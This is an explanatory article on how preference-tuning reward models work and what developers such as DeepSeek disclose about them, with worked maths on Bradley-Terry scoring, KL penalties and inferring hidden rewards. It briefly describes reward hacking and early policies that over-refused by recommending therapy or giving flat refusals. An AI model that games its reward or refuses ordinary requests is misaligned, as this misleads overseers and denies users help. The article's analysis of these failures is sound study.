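# Evaluating claims of helpfulness and harmlessness when the reward models are not disclosed

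## How a final preference-tuning stage works

Companies that build chat models usually finish training with a stage that rewards answers that people or other models judge helpful and harmless. The rewards come from a reward model, a separate program that gives each answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then changes the chat model so that its answers score higher. Developers often publish the finished chat model, or sell access to it, and report that it is helpful and harmless, but they seldom publish the reward model. Outsiders can judge that report only from the chat model's behaviour and whatever the developer has written.

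DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, is a convenient example. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and its developers described their reward models in a paper without releasing them.

### From raw text to a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. DeepSeek trained the smaller of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 trillion tokens. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) notes that every token counts equally at this stage, whatever its quality. The resulting base model continues text in the manner of its data, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

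Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining, but the text is better chosen. The method gives the model no examples of what to avoid, and Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained this way can still give unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers. For a mathematics problem, a simple program can score an answer by checking it against a known solution. Nobody can write such a program for a letter of condolence, so a reward model scores the letter instead.

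Real pipelines are less tidy than this sequence. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, a round of reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning that adds helpfulness and harmlessness to the reward. That last round is the final preference-tuning stage. Versions of the model saved along the way are called checkpoints.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

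Suppose a user asks, "Which cleaning products should I never mix, and why?" Answer A names bleach and ammonia and explains that together they give off a toxic gas. Answer B advises the user to read the product labels. A labeller asked to pick the more helpful answer will presumably pick A. The prompt, the two answers and the labeller's choice make up one preference pair.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic gathered about 118,000 such comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Other developers derive pairs from labellers' rankings of several answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

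To make a reward model, developers typically take a language model and give it a final layer that outputs a single number, the score *r*. They then need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers A to B. If the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.223), or about 0.82. The reward model in effect predicts that about 82 labellers in 100 would choose A.

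Training compares that prediction with the label. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. When the choice is B, the training step lowers A's score and raises B's, and it changes both scores much more than it would if the choice were A. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect what the labellers tended to choose.

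The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82% as 2.0 and 0.5. A score of 2.0 therefore indicates only that an answer is better than one scoring 0.5 for the same prompt, not that it is good.

In pointwise training, a labeller marks individual answers as safe or unsafe, and the reward model learns to predict the probability that an answer is safe. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes prompts in both formats for a judge model, a language model that does the labeller's work. One prompt requires a yes or no answer on whether a single response is harmful, and the other requires a choice between two answers to a Reddit question, based on which would get more upvotes.

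The pointwise format sets a fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable answers, which the pairwise format lacks, but it doesn't record degrees of quality. Answers A and B about cleaning products might both be labelled safe even if only one is useful, and the labels wouldn't show the difference. In a related comparison, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that preference modelling did much better than plain imitation of good examples where the material had many degrees of quality, such as summaries, and about the same where it had only pass and fail. DeepSeek-R1's developers used both formats, pairwise for helpfulness and pointwise for safety.

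### What the training maximises

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to maximise this quantity, in the notation of Wang and colleagues:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, and *y* is an answer that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces for it. The policy's weights, θ, are the only thing that training changes. The term $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, so the first part of the formula is the average score of the policy's answers.

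The second part is the KL penalty, which is a coefficient β multiplied by the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference model is an earlier version of the policy, in the standard recipe a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The log ratio for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of giving it to the reference model's. If the reference model would give an answer 1% of the time and the policy now gives it 20% of the time, the log ratio is ln 20, about 3.0. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior differs more.

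The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. It may give a high score to very different text that no labeller would choose, and a policy trained to raise its score can end up producing that text. Wang and colleagues note that the penalty has no upper limit where the policy assigns probability to answers that have zero probability under the reference model.

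How much the KL penalty restrains the policy depends on its coefficient, β, which can be tiny. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and reported divergences typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.1-point difference separates two answers that labellers would choose 52.5% and 47.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues noted that the penalty might be unnecessary. *DeepSeek-R1* used the same coefficient in its first round of reinforcement learning and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference changed along with the policy. Readers can therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it "used a KL penalty" unless they also know the coefficient and the reference model.

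Training proceeds in small steps. In group relative policy optimisation, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, the policy writes 16 answers to a question and each answer is scored. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers score 2.0, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.0, the results are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The best answer then becomes more probable, the worst becomes less probable, and the middle two stay roughly where they were. Subtracting the average removes any constant added to all the scores, so it doesn't matter here that pairwise scores have no meaningful zero.

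Some developers don't train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, uses the exact solution of the objective above to train the policy directly on preference pairs. These developers have no separate reward model to disclose, so an outsider would need to ask for the preference pairs instead.

### Helpful and harmless in 2022

Askell and colleagues introduced the terms "helpful" and "harmless" to this kind of training in their notes. They describe a helpful model as one that makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question as concisely as it can, asks for details it needs, and ideally redirects ill-informed requests. They describe a harmless model as one that is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. They add that what counts as harmful varies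 between people and cultures.

Bai and colleagues chose not to define "helpful" and "harmless", and let crowdworkers interpret both words as they saw fit. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for assistance with any text-based job and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply, which the training then treated as the worse one. In practice, "helpful" therefore meant whatever these workers picked. At one point, about 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. Their choices agreed with those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, and they often preferred replies with web links that did not work, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful.

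The cleaning-products request shows how the two aims can conflict. A worker on the helpfulness task prefers answer A because it gives the facts and the reason. A red-teamer comparing the same answers might well mark A as more harmful because it also explains how to make a toxic gas. In that case, the pair enters the two datasets with opposite labels.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict in training. Reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on only one of the two datasets did significantly worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture fixed this, more easily in large models than in small ones, but the balance remained delicate. Some of their early policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers attributed this to flat refusals being easy to learn and scoring very well on harmlessness, while helpfulness is hard to learn. Their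 red-teaming data made the problem worse because it showed the model what not to do but almost never included a good reply to a harmful request. They partly fixed the problem by raising the share of helpfulness prompts. Two developers can therefore both report training for helpfulness and harmlessness but produce quite different models because they used different proportions of the two.

### How developers build rewards now

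That setup is outdated in several respects. By *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic was already using human labels only for helpfulness and taking harmlessness judgements from a model. Current systems mix several sources of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, a judge model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and another that marks research reports against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek dropped single-number reward models and had the policy itself grade answers using rubrics. It also replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning with distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others.

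The underlying method has changed less than this suggests. A judge's verdicts on separate criteria are still combined into one number, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, and *Step 3.5 Flash* still uses a Bradley-Terry-style loss to train its comparison judge on preference pairs.

### Four things a developer may withhold

"The reward model is not public" can mean several different things, and a developer may release any one of them without the rest.

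The plainest is the reward model's weights. With them, anyone could score any answer and see directly which of two the training favoured.

The training data consists of preference pairs or safe/unsafe labels. An outsider who has this data can see what the labellers chose and train a substitute model, though not an identical one. Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness comparisons with the paper but only promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later.

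The labelling guidelines, which set out what people or judge models should look for, can include unexpected criteria. The instructions for Anthropic's *helpfulness* task also said that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so the helpfulness labels reflected a little harmlessness too. For a judge model, the guidelines are its prompt and rubrics. The harm prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists sensitive advice given "without modesty or care" as a sign of harm. Removing that clause would probably change some of the labels.

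Outsiders tend to forget the fourth item, tests of the reward model itself rather than the chat model it helped to train. Bai and colleagues published many of these. Their reward model picked the better answer in 86% of a set of comparisons on which people averaged 75%. Its predicted probabilities matched the labellers' actual choices well for helpfulness and slightly less well for the mixture. But it scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". That result gives readers a reason to check the finished model for confident falsehoods, even if they have no access to the weights or the data.

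## List what the developer claims and what it has disclosed

A developer that says it trained a model to be helpful and harmless is making at least five claims, and a reader may have good grounds for believing only some of them.

1. The finished model is helpful and harmless.
2. The final preference-tuning stage made it so.
3. The reward model's scores tracked helpfulness and harmlessness.
4. The model raised its scores by giving better answers, not by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.
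5. The stage rewarded no other aim.

### The evidence each claim needs

If a chat model gives the fuller answer to the cleaning-products question, which names bleach and ammonia, that is a small piece of evidence about the model's behaviour. Anyone with access to the model can collect more, provided they choose the prompts themselves and know whether an external filter (a separate system that blocks or withdraws answers) was running.

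No one can tell from the answer alone how the model learned it. The model may have learned it in supervised fine-tuning, or from a web page about bleach. To credit the final stage, someone has to ask the same question of the checkpoint saved just before that stage. A second training run without the preference rewards would be better evidence, but in practice only the developer can do one.

Even if the final stage did change the answers, the reward model might have preferred this one merely because it was longer. An evaluator can ask for the results of a test on pairs of answers that the developer kept out of the reward model's training and had careful people judge. The labelling guidelines also help, since they show what the developer counted as a better answer.

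A reward model that passes that test can still score answers inaccurately during training, once the policy's answers stop resembling the held-out pairs. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. A developer can check for this by plotting the reward model's score alongside an independent measure of quality throughout training. If the score keeps rising while quality falls, the policy is reward hacking.

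The claim that the stage rewarded no other aim is the hardest to support. Taken literally, it is often false, because developers commonly add rewards for things like correct formatting. It is more useful to ask whether the developer has stated every aim. A complete list of the reward terms, with the data and guidelines behind each, would mostly answer that question, but labels can still reflect preferences that nobody wrote down, such as the fondness of Anthropic's crowdworkers for web links.

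### DeepSeek's first account and its second

DeepSeek published the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, together with the model's weights. That version describes the final preference-tuning stage in one paragraph. The stage was meant to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while refining the model's reasoning, and for general questions it used reward models built on the pipeline of an earlier DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, which follows the reasoning, while the harmlessness reward was based on the whole response, including the reasoning.

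That paragraph contained no dataset sizes, labelling instructions or formulas for the two rewards. The KL coefficient appeared in the paper as a symbol without a value. A reader at the time could download the model and test its behaviour, but had almost no information for checking the other four claims.

Later in 2025, *Nature* published a longer account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025), with a supplement of more than 70 pages. DeepSeek revised the original paper to match. The new material gives some detail about the helpfulness reward but very little about the safety reward.

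### The helpfulness reward

DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, to label answers for helpfulness. It assembled pairs of candidate answers to users' questions outside mathematics, coding and similar reasoning tasks, and had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times. It randomised which answer came first, because a model's judgement can depend on the order. It averaged the four judgements and kept only the 66,000 pairs where the difference in score exceeded 1.

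The *Nature* supplement includes the judge's full instructions. DeepSeek-V3 must first write its own answer, then compare both candidates with it and correct any mistakes. It considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, then their creativity where that matters, and finally whether they leave out anything important. If a question is ambiguous, it should rate asking for clarification as more helpful than guessing. It then chooses one of five verdicts, rating either answer significantly or slightly better or declaring a tie.

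The published accounts don't give the numbers behind those five verdicts. On the obvious scale, "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2. A pair rated "slightly better" all four times would average exactly 1, and DeepSeek would discard it. A pair rated "slightly better" three times and "significantly better" once would average 1.25, and DeepSeek would keep it. If that is the scale, the reward model was trained only on pairs that DeepSeek-V3 judged to be fairly clearly different, with no direct training on closer ones. Yet during reinforcement learning it had to compare many answers by the same policy to the same question, and those may differ only slightly.

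DeepSeek also balanced the average length of preferred and rejected answers across the whole dataset. Without that step, a reward model can learn to favour length itself. Balancing removes the overall link between length and preference, but longer answers could still be preferred more often in some kinds of task and less often in others.

Outsiders can use the published instructions to predict how a model trained on these labels should behave, and then test it. Such a model should be fairly concise and should ask about ambiguous requests. Because DeepSeek-V3 is an open model, anyone can also run the same judge with the same instructions on new pairs and see roughly what the labels would have been. The instructions don't mention harm, and they give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

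The wording used in training follows the judging prompt of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which DeepSeek later reported a high score for the finished model. The benchmark used a different judge, a version of GPT-4, but training and the benchmark applied much the same criteria for a good answer, so a high score there is weaker evidence of helpfulness than an equal score on an unrelated test.

The reward model itself has the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, apart from its scoring layer. DeepSeek trained it on the pairs once through, with inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, and set no length limit when using it to score answers. The paper writes the helpfulness reward as

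$$\text{Reward}_{\text{helpful}} = RM_{\text{helpful}}(\text{Response}_A, \text{Response}_B)$$

The two answers in the brackets are consistent with training the reward model on pairs, but they don't show how the model is used in reinforcement learning, where each of the policy's answers needs its own score. The reward model most likely scores each answer separately, as in the standard recipe. It could also compare each answer with a fixed alternative, and the choice of alternative would then affect the reward.

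### The safety reward

For safety, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers written by models, each marked "safe" or "unsafe" according to "predefined safety guidelines". It trained the second reward model on single answers instead of pairs:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{safety}} = RM_{\text{safety}}(\text{Response})$$

Neither *DeepSeek-R1* nor the supplement includes the guidelines, states whether people or a model applied them, or gives the share of answers that counted as unsafe. The author list credits two researchers with leading data labelling for the whole project, but this doesn't establish who did the labelling. The supplement says both reward models learned from ranked responses, whereas the paper describes separate safe/unsafe labels for the safety model. The paper's account is more specific and probably correct.

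The supplement prints an 11-point safety standard for the external filter on DeepSeek's own online service, and readers can easily mistake this standard for the missing guidelines. The filter checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and the standard to DeepSeek-V3, and the service withdraws the answer if DeepSeek-V3 finds a violation.

Several of the 11 points are predictable, such as bans on helping with weapons, drugs, hacking or self-harm. More particular points require answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". They also forbid predicting earthquakes or stock market crashes in the next six months, explaining how to get around network restrictions, and promising services the assistant can't perform, such as phoning someone.

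DeepSeek does not say anywhere that this standard guided the labels for the safety reward. The labellers may have used the same list, an earlier draft or something different. This matters to anyone who downloads the weights, because they get the effects of the safety reward but not the filter, which stays on DeepSeek's servers. If the labels did follow the 11 points, training rewarded compliance with local policies as well as avoiding harm.

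### How the rewards fit together

The two preference rewards were only part of what the final stage rewarded. In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the total is

$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

The reasoning term comes from rules that check the answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. The general term is the score from one of the two reward models plus a reward for correct format:

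$$\text{Reward}_{\text{general}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reward model}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

The language term is the share of words in the target language, so that the model doesn't drift between Chinese and English while reasoning:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{Num}(\text{Words}_{\text{target}})}{\text{Num}(\text{Words})}$$

DeepSeek's final stage therefore did reward other aims, and the developers stated them. The language reward is a good example of disclosure because they gave its formula, explained why they used it, and tested its effect on a smaller model. In that test, reported in the supplement, language consistency gradually declined without the reward and held steady with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The developers disclosed nothing comparable for the safety reward.

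DeepSeek scored answers to each general question with only one of its two reward models, depending on whether it had put the question in the helpfulness set or the safety set. The cleaning-products question could plausibly have gone into either. In the helpfulness set, a full explanation would score well, with no penalty for explaining how toxic gas forms. In the safety set, a flat refusal would presumably count as safe, and a useful warning would earn no extra reward. Because no single score covered both aims, the policy had to learn the balance between them from the mixture of questions.

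That mixture is hard to work out from the published figures. The supplement lists 66,000 general questions for helpfulness and says the dataset includes 12,000 for harmlessness. The ratio is 5.5 to 1 if these groups are separate, or 4.5 to 1 if the 66,000 include the 12,000. The helpfulness reward model was also trained on 66,000 preference pairs, and the supplement doesn't make clear whether the same questions served both purposes. If they did, the reward model was scoring new answers to questions from its own training data.

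The final stage ran for 1,700 steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* states that the general questions and preference rewards were used only in the last 400. The developers limited this part because longer training on the preference rewards risked reward hacking. In the first round of reinforcement learning, each step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each. DeepSeek kept most of the first round's settings for the final stage. If it kept the batch size, the 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions and 204,800 answers. Some of those questions were still mathematics or coding problems. On that assumption, the policy was trained on no more than about a fifth of the general questions, and the proportion of safety questions among them could differ from the ratios above.

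The terms in the sum also lack a common scale. The language term can't exceed 1, but DeepSeek doesn't report how widely the reward model's scores vary across answers to the same question. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a modest gain in helpfulness outweighed a paragraph in the wrong language.

### What remains unpublished

The supplement lists what DeepSeek released: the weights of DeepSeek-R1, of a sister model trained without supervised fine-tuning, and of six smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, along with code for running them, usage guidelines and a data sample. The list does not include the reward models' weights, the preference pairs or the safety labels.

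The list also omits three intermediate checkpoints, which DeepSeek calls Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Dev3 comes from just before the final stage, so it would be the most useful to an outsider judging what that stage did. *DeepSeek-R1* does report benchmark scores for Dev3, and the finished model scores much higher on tests of user preference. But Dev3 predates all 1,700 steps, including the 1,300 without preference rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward models.

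DeepSeek published no such comparison for harmlessness. It published extensive safety tests of the finished model, with and without the external filter, but none of any earlier checkpoint. The reported results are therefore compatible with a final stage that made the model much safer, had no effect, or made it slightly less safe.

DeepSeek also does not report held-out accuracy for either reward model, or how often DeepSeek-V3's helpfulness verdicts matched those of people. The supplement does report that GPT-4o, which DeepSeek used to grade the safety tests of finished models, agreed with human assessors more than 95% of the time. That rate does not measure the accuracy of the labels or the reward models used in training.

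The developers disclosed more about reward hacking. They published a graph from a run in which the helpfulness score rose while performance on programming problems fell, and they limited the number of steps to reduce that risk. They published no equivalent for the safety reward.

DeepSeek's disclosures are most useful to an outsider for assessing the model's behaviour and the design of the helpfulness reward. The claim that the model has no unstated aims depends heavily on the safety guidelines, which are among the least documented parts of the training.

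### How this compares with other developers

DeepSeek is not unusually secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. DeepSeek was in a middle group with Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, which averaged 36.

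The fall from 58 to 40 somewhat overstates the change. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies they had not scored before, such as DeepSeek. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including DeepSeek and Anthropic, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Even so, most of the companies scored in both years lost points, and training data was one of the most opaque topics.

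Developers can publish a model's weights without being open about its training. Wan and colleagues found that, among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs had an average transparency score of 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words or word-pieces with a test question, but acknowledged that paraphrased questions could get through. An outsider who wants evidence about a model's behaviour therefore has good reason to write new prompts.

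The index's scores need some interpretation for preference tuning, because the nearest indicators cover data that people or models created for training. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave DeepSeek no points for disclosing its sources of human-generated data, its instructions to the people who produced it, or their pay and conditions. It gave one point for the sources of synthetic data and another for its purpose.

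Those two points have little to do with the reward models. To justify them, Stanford CRFM mainly cites DeepSeek's description of the examples used for early supervised fine-tuning. The zero for instructions is consistent with the supplement including the full judging prompt, because that indicator covers only instructions for human-generated data. A company could earn the point for human data sources by naming an internal annotation team and an outside vendor, without releasing any preference pairs. The index is useful for judging how open a company is in general, but a reader interested in the reward has to check the documents item by item.

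The following table does this for the two accounts of DeepSeek-R1 and for the 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues.

| Item | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, revised paper and supplement | Bai and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of helpfulness data | Not given | 66,000 pairs | About 118,000 comparisons |
| Amount of harmlessness data | Not given | 106,000 prompts with labelled answers | About 44,000 comparisons |
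| Who judged helpfulness | Not given | DeepSeek-V3 | Crowdworkers |
| Who judged harmlessness | Not given | Not given | Crowdworkers |
| Helpfulness instructions | Not given | Printed in full | Described |
| Harmlessness instructions | Not given | Mentioned, not published | Described |
| The labelled data | Not released | Not released | Helpfulness data released, harmlessness data promised |
| Reward model's accuracy | Not given | Not given | Reported |
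| KL coefficient | Not given | 0.001 in the first round, most settings kept for the second | 0.001 |
| Reward model's weights | Not released | Not released | Not released |

The older paper measures its reward model better, showing readers the model's errors as well as its average accuracy. DeepSeek's revised account has one advantage over it, because its helpfulness judge is a model that outsiders can run with the original instructions, while nobody can reassemble Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers.

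The items to request also depend on the training method. When the policy does its own grading, as in DeepSeek-V4, there are no separate reward-model weights to release, so an outsider would need the rubrics, the grading prompt and the version of the policy that did the grading.

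## What behaviour can reveal about a hidden reward

DeepSeek has not released its reward models, but anyone can download the model whose behaviour they shaped. An outsider can partly infer the rewards from that behaviour if training has found the best policy for its objective and the outsider also has the reference model. Even then, some facts about the reward do not affect behaviour, and real training complicates the inference further.

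### The policy that maximises the objective

Each prompt contributes its own term to the training objective, so it is enough to find the best policy for one prompt. With the prompt left out of the notation, the policy should maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The quickest proof starts with the solution and shows that no policy can beat it. Multiply each reference probability by exp(*r*/β), then divide by the total, *Z*, so that the results add up to 1:

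$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy does not affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\* itself. An ideally tuned model therefore gives each answer with a probability proportional to the reference probability times exp(*r*/β).

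In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues (2022) interpret this as an update of beliefs. The reference model supplies the prior probabilities, and the reward acts as evidence that makes some answers more credible than others. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for agents that take a series of actions.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the two models:

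$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The equation is the basis of direct preference optimisation, but an outsider who has the models can also use it to infer the reward. Anyone who can compute both models' probabilities can compute the log ratio in the first term. Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) from those probabilities, because it is a sum over all possible answers that includes their unknown rewards. But *Z*(*x*) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when an outsider compares the rewards of two answers.

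### A worked example

Suppose the model can respond to the cleaning-products question in only three ways: refuse, advise the user to read the labels, or explain in full which products give off toxic gas. The calculation below uses β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Tuned probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
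| Read the labels | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Full explanation | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.79, which is *Z*, and dividing each of its entries by *Z* gives the tuned probabilities. An outsider who knows only the two columns of probabilities can fill in the last column. Its entries rise by 1.00 from each answer to the next, as the rewards do.

The rewards could equally have been 100, 101 and 102. Adding 100 to each multiplies every entry in the fourth column by the same factor, which cancels on division by *Z*. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. This difference can vary between prompts, so behaviour can't show whether the reward model scored answers to the cleaning-products question higher than answers to a question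 about tax.

A tuned model's behaviour can't reveal whether the rewards for all answers to a prompt were shifted by the same amount. This matters little for a reward model trained on preference pairs, because its scores have no meaningful zero. It matters more for DeepSeek's safety reward model, which was trained on separate "safe" and "unsafe" labels. For a refusal and two other answers, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 might mean that it classed all three as safe, while rewards of −3, −2 and −1 might mean that it classed all three as unsafe, with the refusal the most unsafe. Both sets of rewards produce the same tuned model.

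The scale of the rewards is also uncertain unless the outsider knows β. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with a β of 0.5 would have given the same values of *r*/β, and therefore the same policy. The outsider therefore cannot distinguish a strong preference under a heavy penalty from a weak preference under a light one.

The reference model is just as important. An outsider without it might assume that the untuned model gave all three answers equally often. The estimated gap between the full explanation and the refusal would then be log(0.53/0.18), or about 1.08, when the true gap is 2. The estimate is 0.92 too low because the refusal was more likely than the full explanation in the reference model.

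Assuming the wrong reference model can even reverse the inferred ranking of the rewards. If the rewards stay the same but the reference model refuses 98% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 1% of the time, the tuned model still refuses about 91% of the time. Someone looking only at the tuned model would probably conclude that training rewarded refusals, although the refusal had the lowest reward of the three answers. If they assumed a uniform reference, they would estimate the refusal's reward to be about 2.6 points higher than the full explanation's, when it was 2 points lower.

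### General results on identifiability

Researchers were studying how to infer a reward function from a system's behaviour long before chat models existed. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and the observer assumes that the system is pursuing that reward function. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited observations of the available kind would single it out.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell considered a system that always takes the action leading to the most total reward, with no KL penalty. It moves among a finite number of states, and the reward depends only on the state. They worked out every reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. If the system takes action *a*\* in every state, the condition is that, for every other action *a*,

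$$(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0$$

Here *R* lists the rewards of the states, $P_a$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under action *a*, *I* is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The condition means that no other action may lead to more future reward than *a*\*. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, so any behaviour is compatible with having no goal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed heuristics for choosing among the compatible rewards, such as picking the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives, but the observations don't support that choice over the others. According to *Offline Inverse RL*, later researchers turned to computing the whole set of compatible rewards.

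In the three-answer example, a model trained without the KL penalty would always give the full explanation. An observer would learn that no other answer had a higher reward, but not whether the lead was 2 points or 0.001. With the penalty, the model sometimes gives the lower-reward answers, and how often it gives each one is evidence of the size of the gaps.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, made use of this. They studied systems that receive a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping their choices random, so that every action retains some probability. They assumed that the observer knows λ, γ, the exact policy and the probability of each next state, and sees every action in every state again and again. Under those conditions, the observer can choose any function *v* of the states, and exactly one reward function fits both *v* and the policy:

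$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

In this formula, *s* is a state, *a* is an action, and *T* is the probability of moving to the next state *s*′. The function *v* is the total future reward expected from a state, and the policy gives no information about it. In a single exchange with a chat model, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. No state follows, so the last term vanishes and *v* becomes the unknown constant for each prompt. Counting the quantities leads to the same result. Three possible answers have three rewards but only two independent probabilities, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

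The randomness bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. For a chat model with any other reference, an outsider has to subtract $\lambda \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from the formula. The worked example omitted this term because it assumed a uniform reference.

Cao and colleagues also proved that if two systems pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or discount the future at different rates, their policies together determine the reward up to one overall constant. Comparing the two policies lets an observer separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what follows. This doesn't help with single exchanges, which have no later states to compare, so even if a developer trained ten chat models against one reward model, the constant for each prompt would remain unknown.

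Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued the changes to a reward that can't be detected from different kinds of data. If the data come from a policy that takes all the best actions, any change that keeps the same actions best is undetectable. If the policy chooses at random, with exponentially higher probability for better actions, far fewer changes are undetectable. One of them is potential shaping, which adds an amount on entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. For text produced word by word, this would move reward from the end of an answer to the middle without changing which complete answers score higher. It makes little difference here, because reward models normally score complete answers.

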